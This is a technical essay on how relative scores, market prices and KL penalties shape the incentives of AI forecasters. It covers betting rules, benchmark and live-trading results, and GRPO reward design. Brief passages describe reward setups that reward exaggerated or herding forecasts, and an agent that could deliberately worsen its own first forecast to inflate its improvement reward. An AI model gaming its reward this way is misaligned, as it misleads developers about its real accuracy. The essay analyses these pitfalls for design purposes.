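Suppose a merger needs approval from two regulators, each of which independently has a 50% chance of approving it. The market price starts at 25% and must stay between 1% and 99%. The AI has learned that the first regulator refused, so the merger cannot happen. Bailey knows the second regulator's decision and trades after the AI.

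If the AI honestly lowers the price to 1%, it earns about $28. It could instead raise the price to 50%, as an honest trader would after learning that the first regulator had approved. This costs $41. If the second regulator approved, Bailey concludes that the merger is certain and raises the price to 99%. The AI then lowers it to 1% and earns $460. If the second regulator refused, Bailey lowers the price to 1% and the AI earns nothing more. Bluffing therefore earns about $189 in expectation.

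The bluff works only if Bailey trusts the price, and a trader who expected bluffs would react less to it. Chen and colleagues showed that honest betting is not an equilibrium when traders' pieces of information are independent, as the two decisions are here. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that this happens because such pieces of information complement each other, and after an honest first bet the second trader effectively has both.

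The opposite holds when the pieces of information are independent once the outcome is fixed, as with two polls of the same election whose errors are unrelated. The polls show much the same thing, so a bettor who waits lets a rival use the information first. Chen and colleagues found that honest betting is the only equilibrium here. They also proposed shrinking the payments over time, which makes bluffing less profitable, and proved that the price then converges to the one that would result if everyone revealed their information. University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* reports on another model, in which bluffing is profitable more often than researchers had thought.

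### Kelly betting and the log score

In an ordinary market, traders choose how much to stake. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. At fair odds, a contract on the event costs q and a contract against it costs 1 − q. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark, shows that a Kelly bettor, who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, puts a share p of their wealth on an event they give probability p, and 1 − p against it, whatever the price.

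Each dollar then becomes p/q dollars if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. The logarithm of this multiplier is the log difference from the earlier section on subtracting scores. If the true chance is b, wealth therefore grows at an average rate per bet of

KL(b‖q) − KL(b‖p).

The AI that believes 70% when the price is 60% multiplies its wealth by 1.17 if the rate is cut and by 0.75 if it isn't. This amounts to staking a quarter of its wealth on the cut, because a pair of opposite contracts costs $1 and pays $1 either way. If its belief is right, the growth rate is 0.0216, and after 100 independent bets of this kind a typical bettor has nearly nine times the original sum.

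A bettor who used a forecast of 90% would stake three-quarters of its wealth each time. Its growth rate is −0.132, so after 100 bets it has typically lost almost everything. Its expected wealth still rises by 12.5% per bet, compared with 4.2% for the honest bettor, because a few unusually lucky sequences of bets raise the average. Anyone who judges a single round of bets by expected profit therefore has an incentive to exaggerate.

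### Betting at a fixed price

Large exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, lists of the prices at which other traders are willing to buy or sell. A small order barely affects the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, examined how accuracy turns into profit in such markets. Their rule based on the Brier score buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if p is below q. At a fixed price, the profit is

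2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the Brier difference. Averaging over the outcomes and subtracting the costs of trading gives

expected profit = expected score difference + distance from the price − trading losses.

The distance is (p − q)² for the Brier score and KL(q‖p) for the log score. If this distance is at least as large as the trading losses, a forecaster more accurate than the price profits on average. A forecaster less accurate than the price can also profit. The table shows this for a true chance of 70%, a price of 60% and no trading losses.

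| Forecast p | Contracts bought | Expected Brier difference | Distance term | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 against the event | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 60% (the price) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **70%** (the belief) | 0.2 | **+0.01** | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| 90% | 0.6 | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.06 |
| 100% | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.16 | **+0.08** |

If the price is 60 cents and the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 90% is less accurate than the price, yet its expected profit is three times that of the honest forecast of 70%. Each contract has an expected profit of 10 cents regardless of the forecast, and a higher forecast means buying more contracts. Exaggeration increases the expected profit only when the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true chance. If the true chance were 50%, the forecast of 90% would lose 0.06 on average, and the forecast of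 70% would lose 0.02.

A trader with its own money has no need to misreport its forecast, since it can buy more. The incentive to misreport arises when an evaluator turns forecasts into bets by a fixed rule and ranks forecasters by profit. Profit is then linear in the forecast, so an AI that believes 70% when the reference is lower does best by reporting 100%.

Ranking by return per dollar staked removes this reward but does not penalise exaggeration. If a forecaster triples the gap between each forecast and the price, and no forecast goes past 0 or 100%, its stakes and profits also triple. Its return per dollar stays the same, but its Brier score may become much worse.

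In Hanson's market, buying contracts raises their price, which cancels the reward for distance from the reference. Under the quadratic version of his rule, which uses the Brier score, raising the price from 60% to 90% also means buying 0.6 contracts, but they cost 75 cents on average instead of 60. Each contract is worth 70 cents on average, so the expected loss is 5 cents per contract and 0.03 in total, which equals the Brier difference. The extra 15 cents on 0.6 contracts adds up to 0.09, which equals the distance term. Gu and colleagues proved that the extra cost always cancels the distance term in this kind of market. In an order book, the price impact depends on the size of the order and on how much other traders are offering, so a small bettor keeps most of the distance term and a large one may lose it.

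How a forecaster divides its stake also matters when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prices are 80%, 10% and 10%, the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%, and the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecast is slightly more accurate than the prices on the Brier score. But a Kelly bettor using it loses 28 cents per dollar on average, because the Kelly rule depends on ratios, so the cut from 10% to 4% on the third outcome counts as a large disagreement. The rule based on differences makes a profit. Gu and colleagues proved that essentially no other rule guarantees a profit to every forecaster more accurate than the prices.

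### Accuracy and returns on Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena gives language models the same news and market prices and asks them for probabilities on live events from Kalshi. To measure returns, it bets $1 on each market, for the event if the forecast is above the price and against it otherwise. Only the side of the bet depends on the forecast, so forecasts of 61% and 99% earn the same when the price is 60%.

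Yang and colleagues use an example to show that this return can disagree with the Brier score. An event has a true chance of 60%, and the market price is 50%. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.2625, better than the 0.33 for a forecast of 90%. But a bettor using the 45% forecast would bet against the event and lose 10 cents per contract on average, while one using the 90% forecast would bet on it and gain 10 cents.

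The table gives their results for five models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them sports.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |

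Grok 4 came second on accuracy but fourth on returns. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than the market price, though well within the margin of error, and still lost almost 6 cents on the dollar. Using the market price itself as the forecast lost 10 cents. Fees probably explain part of these losses, since Yang and colleagues note that they can make the prices of opposite contracts add up to more than $1. Betting the same amount on every market also ignores how strongly the forecaster disagrees with the price. Since $1 buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but barely more than one at 95 cents, a few long shots can have a large effect on the average return.

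### Simulated bets with newer models

Gu and colleagues tested their betting rule on 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models, mostly from Prophet Arena's data. The simulation used the prices at which traders could buy or sell, but assumed that bets did not move those prices. Most models lost money. The table shows five of the strongest. Letters mark different prompts, and returns are percentages of the money staked.

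| Model | From the score difference | From distance | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the price but still made a profit, like the 90% forecast in the earlier example. The same algebra suggests that its forecasts contained useful information but moved too far from the price. If they had moved only a quarter as far, its score difference would have been about +2 instead of −15.4. That calculation uses hindsight, and the confidence interval for the model's return is wide, from 2.3% to 33.3%. The models also forecast different sets of events, so small gaps between them mean little.

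Staking more on larger disagreements can also increase losses. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 58 trades from an AI agent on Polymarket with different stakes. The agent lost 10.7% with equal stakes and 55.5% with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%, and those furthest from the price were often the most wrong. A version that rejected doubtful trades and used a quarter of the Kelly stake gained 15.9%, but on only 42 trades.

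### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and decided on trades every 15 to 45 minutes. They could put at most 15% of their account in any one market. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket with real money.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
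|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0% | 0 |

All six models lost money on Kalshi. The average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%, but that run lasted four weeks and the average includes a model that never traded. The other five lost 1.4% on average. The models chose their own markets on Polymarket but had a fixed list of 29 series of markets on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of that choice from differences in pricing between the exchanges.

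Part of the losses must come from trading costs. The gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents and could sell only at 48 immediately lost 4% of its stake. Frequent trading repeats this cost, though Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most with the fewest trades.

Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a demanding test of forecasting because it requires being right where the crowd is wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit mixes accuracy with timing, stake size and appetite for risk, and they designed their Alpha Score to avoid this. The Polymarket results support the objection. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, the highest share of any model, but lost money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and nearly broke even. A winning bet at 90 cents earns only 10 cents, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the prices.

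*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trading by language models on snapshots of 38,666 Polymarket markets. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, most of the models also lost money under realistic trading conditions.

The live pilot by Gu and colleagues went better. They gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026 using their Brier-based rule. The agent filled 236 orders in 129 markets and ended with $360.67 after paying $26 in fees, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few trades made most of the profit. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, present the pilot as a check that the rule can stay profitable after real trading costs, and say it does not establish a reliable profit. Bets from a $200 account are also too small to move most prices, so the pilot is weak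 evidence of how the rule would perform with larger sums.

Companies claim much larger profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, says it is beating the stock market by 25%. The founder of Preseen, whose bots did well in Metaculus's spring tournament, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The post's author believes both claims, but companies that lose money have less reason to say so.

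A bettor growing its money at the Kelly rate would need about 500 successive bets with the advantage in the rate-cut example to achieve the 57,000-fold gain Preseen claims, or two to three bets a day for seven months. It would stake a quarter of its wealth each time, so its bets would reach hundreds of thousands of dollars by the end. Few markets could absorb bets of that size without a large change in price. Preseen's founder said he could not repeat the result because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

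## Relative scores as training rewards for AI forecasters

Developers can also use relative scores to train a forecaster. In reinforcement learning, a language model answers the same question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the better ones and less likely to write answers like the worse ones. The events must happen after the model's original training data ends, and the model sees only news from before a cutoff date, so it can't remember the outcome or read about it.

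### Subtracting the group's average

The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. Its reference is the average score of the group of answers. An answer's advantage is its own score minus that average, and each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ (advantage of answer i) × ∇ ln π(answer i),

where π(answer i) is the probability that the model writes answer i, and ∇ ln π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest.

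Suppose the true chance of an interest rate cut is 70% and the model's four answers are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Forecast | Advantage if the bank cuts | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| **70%** (the true chance) | +0.045 | −0.055 | **+0.015** |
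| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

On any one question, luck decides which answer gains most. Over many such questions, training favours the 70% answer.

Subtracting the average doesn't change which answer is best. If every answer received the same reward c, the average update would be c × Σ π ∇ ln π, which equals c × ∇ Σ π. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the average update is zero. Machine-learning researchers call the subtracted quantity a baseline.

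The group average includes the answer's own score, so it is not quite a constant. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this only scales the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the update is seven-eighths as large and in the same direction. Some methods leave the answer's own score out of the average, as Metaculus's Peer score does.

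A baseline reduces noise in the reward. The raw reward of the 70% answer is −0.09 if the bank cuts and −0.49 if it does not, a swing of 0.40 that depends only on the outcome. Subtracting the group average reduces the swing to 0.10. Subtracting the score of a 60% market price instead would reduce it to 0.20. Doing both adds nothing, because the market's score is the same for every answer to a question and cancels when the group average is subtracted. A developer who rewards a model for its score relative to the market's and then subtracts the group average is therefore training it on the plain Brier score.

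This reasoning holds only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Suppose a developer plans to average five answers into one forecast and gives all five the Brier score of the average. The five rewards are identical, so subtracting their mean leaves zero, and the model learns nothing. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when rewards depend on the group, GRPO trains each answer to beat the others instead of raising the group's total. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for reproducing the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model onto the majority's answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

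### Dividing by the group's spread

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, this is 0.079 if the bank cuts and 0.146 if it does not, so the division gives a cut nearly twice as much weight as no cut. The expected advantages of the four answers become −0.64, −0.07, +0.29 and +0.42, which makes the 80% answer the best. The model now learns as if the true chance of a cut were 81%.

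The distortion feeds on itself. For any smooth proper score, a small change in the forecast p matters p/(1 − p) times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. If the model's answers cluster closely around p, dividing by the spread therefore makes training aim for

target odds = true odds × p/(1 − p).

A model whose answers cluster around the correct 70% is pushed toward 84%, then higher still. The target is above the current forecast when the true chance is above 50% and below it when the true chance is below 50%. This distortion is similar to the one caused by dividing by the reference's Brier score on each question, except that the multiplier is the odds of the model's own current forecast.

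Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 types of event, each with its own true frequency. They rewarded a simple model with the log score. With the division, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every type with a frequency below one half and 99% for every type above it. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was almost the same either way, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

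Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. On such questions, the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between options. In their training runs, it made forecasts too sharp and worsened both the Brier and log scores, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Five proper scores, one model

Even without this distortion, the choice of proper score can affect what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, five times, changing only the reward. They generated 8,041 yes/no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, trained on 7,076 and kept 965 for testing. The model read summaries of earlier news and gave eight answers per question. The reward depended only on the final probability.

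The five rewards, all strictly proper, were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family has two parameters that determine where errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group average but did not divide by the spread, because they wanted to preserve the proper score's incentive. They left out the KL penalty for the same reason. They argue that with the penalty, training would trade forecast quality against closeness to a reference model instead of maximising the expected score.

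The last three columns of the table come from a statistical model that splits each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are systematically too high or too low), more information (forecasts that track what decides the outcome) and less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). The values are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means training made that component worse.

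| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Training improved the model with every reward. Since 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Against that reference, the untrained model had a ratio skill score of 0.09 and the Brier-trained model 0.19. The questions came from news stories, not markets, so we can't tell from these results how either model compares with a consensus.

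The log and Brier rewards each reduced the estimated error by about 10%. About 60% of each reduction came from lower bias, which fits with the trained models giving low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. The Brier reward also taught the model more about which events would happen, while the log reward made its answers more consistent.

Two scores that create the same theoretical incentive can produce different models, because training stops long before the optimum and the size of each advantage depends on the shape of the score. Suppose an event happens after one answer gave it 2% and another gave it 20%. Under the log score, the difference in score between those answers is 7.5 times the difference between answers of 50% and 68%, but under the Brier score it is only 2.2 times as large. The log reward therefore puts much more weight on correcting forecasts that are too close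 to zero than the Brier reward does.

Some of the differences in the table are due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gaps between most of the rewards. The contrast between more information and less noise also appeared in the repeated runs. The runs used different amounts of computing, since the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one. All of these results come from one model and one dataset.

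A proper score may also not be enough as a reward when the model has to come up with the answer itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), adding accuracy to the Brier score worked better on such questions than the Brier score alone. The paper suggests this is because a low-confidence answer gets nearly the same Brier score whether it is right or wrong, so the model has little incentive to explore unlikely answers. The accuracy bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't change the incentive to report that confidence truthfully.

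### Market prices as training labels

Outcomes are a noisy training signal because, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes, a lucky guess may turn out right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Some researchers therefore replace the outcome with the market price. The reward might be −(p − q)², which is highest when the forecast p equals the price q. This trains the model to match the reference forecast rather than beat it.

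Price labels are available immediately, before the event happens. Their effect on accuracy depends on the kind of errors in the prices. Suppose a model is learning the probability of a type of event that happens 70% of the time, and the market always prices it at 60%. Price labels teach the model 60%, a squared error of 0.01, no matter how many examples it sees. Learning from the outcomes of N examples gives an expected squared error of 0.21/N, which is larger than 0.01 for fewer than 21 examples and smaller for more. If the market's errors were instead random, such as ten points too high in one case and ten points too low in the next, they would average out, and the model would learn much better from prices than from outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes among the errors that a model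 can inherit.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis posted in June 2026, tested how noise from random outcomes affects training. Levy trained a small model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. The second treated the correct number as a percentage probability, tossed a coin weighted by it, and rewarded the model as if the answer were 0 or 100. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model gave the right number about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second, which was no better than the 67.5% it reached in the third.

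However, Levy's training divided rewards by the group's spread. This does little harm when the label is a fixed number, because there is only one possible outcome to weight. With coin-toss labels, it pushes a correct answer of 60 toward 100, so the experiment put the coin-toss version at a disadvantage unrelated to noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens the thesis's results on learning from outcomes.

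Levy then trained Qwen 2.5 models on the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket, with a short news summary for each and the current price as the label. Levy measured success by the average expected log score of the forecasts, treating the market price as the true probability.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
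| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (no extra training) | −0.62 | |

The small models were closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. A program that copied the market price would get the best possible result on this measure, so being closer doesn't show that they forecast events better. Longer news summaries improved Claude's results much more than the small models'. Levy also tried training models on the outcomes of resolved questions, with Wikipedia as the source of information, but those models ended up answering 50% to every question.

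Levy concludes that training on prices is much faster than training on outcomes. That may hold for a few hundred questions, but Turtel and colleagues' model improved considerably when trained on the outcomes of several thousand questions, without dividing by the spread.

A model trained to match market prices also loses what would make it useful alongside them, since a perfect copy of the price adds nothing to it. On the MarketLiquid benchmark, the *AIA Forecaster* system was less accurate than the market price, but the best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone.

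Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, arguing that a model trained only on market predictions will find it hard to surpass the market. They propose training on both prices and outcomes, or adding a KL term that draws the model toward the price. If half of the reward is the negative Brier score and the other half is −(p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the price, an AI that believes 70% when the price is 60% does best by reporting 65%. The mixed reward gives a steadier signal but makes strategic herding the best policy.

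### Learning to search, with outcomes as the reward

The two most developed recent systems both learn from outcomes and learn to find their own evidence. Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before forecasting. It trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of which it forecast on several dates before they resolved. Each answer was compared only with others for the same question and date.

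Training lowered AlphaBet's Brier score, summed over all the options of each question, from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. A forecast giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624. Part of the gain came from seeing each event on several dates during training, since a version that saw each event on only one date scored 0.668. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

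To separate the effects of better searching and better judgement, Ye and colleagues gave different models the same sets of articles. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

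AlphaBet still trails the crowd after training. Ye and colleagues report that its log difference from the crowd's forecast rose from −0.726 before training to −0.399 after. This means the probability it gave the actual outcome was typically about half the crowd's before training and about two-thirds afterward.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. They hid the market price because every model they tested moved toward the crowd's forecast when shown the price, and none reliably beat that forecast. Hiding the price worsened Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the size of any effect from training.

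On 265 test questions selected for prices between 10% and 90%, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. The margin was wider on the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, where the crowd was undecided, with scores of 0.274 and 0.281. The trained model's margins over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models were also wider on these questions.

These margins are small and the scores are poor. If the two leading models' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores on 104 questions would be about 0.015, twice the gap. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten both models on both sets. The crowd scored 0.189 overall and 0.232 on the undecided questions. Most of the TimeSeek models, by contrast, had scored better than prices that were near 50%.

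Training had clearer effects on the model's behaviour. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all. The reward is one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 for a missing answer. A forecast of 50% always receives 0.75, so declining to answer is never the model's best option.

### Rewards for improving on an earlier prediction

An earlier model can also supply the reference during training. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, apply the idea to the basic task of language models, predicting the next word of a text. Before predicting, the model writes a short passage of reasoning. Its reward is

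ln(probability of the actual next word after the reasoning) − ln(probability the reference gives that word).

The reference is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, and it predicts without writing out reasoning. The reward is the log difference from the earlier section on subtracting scores, applied to predicting a word instead of an event. It is positive when the reasoning improved the prediction.

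In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method, the reference affects the reward that developers see during training, but not what the model learns. The method samples several passages of reasoning for the same word and subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward. The reference's term is the same for every passage, so it cancels. If the model gives the word a probability of 20% after one passage and 10% after another, their rewards differ by ln 2 whether the reference gave the word 5% or 50%. This undercuts their argument that the reference has to lag behind the model because otherwise the reward would shrink toward zero and invite degenerate strategies.

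The method raised a small Qwen model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text raised it only to 30.9. The gain came from rewarding useful reasoning, and a plain log score would have given the same training signal.

The reference forecast would affect the AI's incentives if the reward were not a simple difference between scores. Suppose a developer rewards improvements over an earlier model but gives zero, instead of a negative reward, when the AI does worse. If the earlier model forecast 60%, an AI that believes the probability is 70% expects a Brier reward of 0.049 if it reports 70% and 0.112 if it reports 100%, because it no longer loses reward when it is wrong.

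A model that controls the reference can also raise its reward by making the reference worse. A searching agent might record a forecast before its first search and be rewarded for how much its final forecast improves on that first one. Suppose its final forecast is 70%, which is also what it believes. Its expected improvement is 0.01 if its first forecast was 60%, but 0.49 if it was 0%.

Making the reference depend on the model's own probability can be useful when the developer designs it carefully. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that picks one of several options and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave to that option. The right-or-wrong reward alone would teach the model to put all its probability on the most likely option, and the subtraction removes that incentive. If the model gives 90% to an option that is right 70% of the time, picking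 it gives an average reward of −0.2, while picking the alternative gives +0.2, so training shifts probability to the alternative until the model reaches 70%. The expected update follows the Brier score, even though the checking program only marks answers right or wrong. In each of three training runs, the calibration error was lower than with ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

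## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models also use a reference in a way that does change what a model should report. They reward the model for good answers but reduce the reward as the model moves away from what an earlier model would have written. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers the reward model scores highly. The earlier model, called the reference policy, is usually the language model as it stood before this training.

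### The penalty and the best policy under it

Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training writes the answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy writes it, and r(y) the answer's reward. KL-anchored fine-tuning maximises

average reward of the model's answers − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective comes from control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers apply it. The model usually receives its reward at the end of the answer, but it pays the penalty on each token, a word or part of a word. The cost is about β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for that token.

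The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model should write what the reference policy writes, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). Putting this into the objective turns it into

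β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The model can affect only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy writes a good answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The best policy writes it 12% of the time if β is 5, 45% if β is 0.5 and 94% if β is 0.2. An answer that the reference policy never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

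### Relative scores and KL penalties

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance (b = 0.8), the reference forecast is 30% (q = 0.3), and the forecaster reports p. Under the relative log score, the expected score is KL(b‖q) − KL(b‖p), or 0.534 minus a term that is zero when the forecaster reports 80%. The reference's score does not depend on p, so it does not change which report is best.

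A KL penalty does depend on the report. If a developer rewards the log score and subtracts KL(q‖p), the expected reward is

(b + q) ln p + (2 − b − q) ln(1 − p) + a constant.

This is twice the expected log score of someone who believes (b + q)/2, so the best report is 55%. Reporting 55% instead of their actual belief lowers the forecaster's expected log score by 0.138.

Fine-tuning uses the other order, KL(p‖q), and the reward depends on the answer the model gives rather than on an outcome in the world. Suppose the model can only answer "yes" or "no", and the reference policy answers "yes" 30% of the time. Let the reward for each answer be the logarithm of the probability that the belief b gives it, which is ln 0.8 for "yes" and ln 0.2 for "no". Without a penalty, the best policy is to always answer "yes". With β at 1, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of "yes", 0.3/0.7,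 by the belief's odds, 0.8/0.2. The result is about 1.71, so the best policy answers "yes" about 63% of the time.

This multiplication resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as new evidence. It makes sense if the belief b contains only information that the reference lacks. If b already takes the reference into account, multiplying by the reference counts the same information twice.

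Now let the reward be relative to the reference, ln(b/q). Writing the penalty out in full gives

p ln(b/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b)/(1 − q)) − KL(p‖q) = −KL(p‖b).

The q terms cancel because the relative reward favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, by just as much as the penalty discourages them. The remaining expression is highest when p equals b, so the model should answer "yes" exactly 80% of the time. The cancellation works only if β is 1 and both terms use the same reference.

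| What the model maximises | Best p when b = 0.8 and q = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Log score | 0.80 |
| Log score minus the reference's log score | 0.80 |
| Log score minus KL(q‖p) | 0.55 |
| Reward ln b, minus KL(p‖q) | 0.63 |
| Reward ln(b/q), minus KL(p‖q) | 0.80 |
| Reward ln(b/q), minus 2 × KL(p‖q) | 0.57 |
| Reward ln(b/q), minus ½ × KL(p‖q) | 0.97 |

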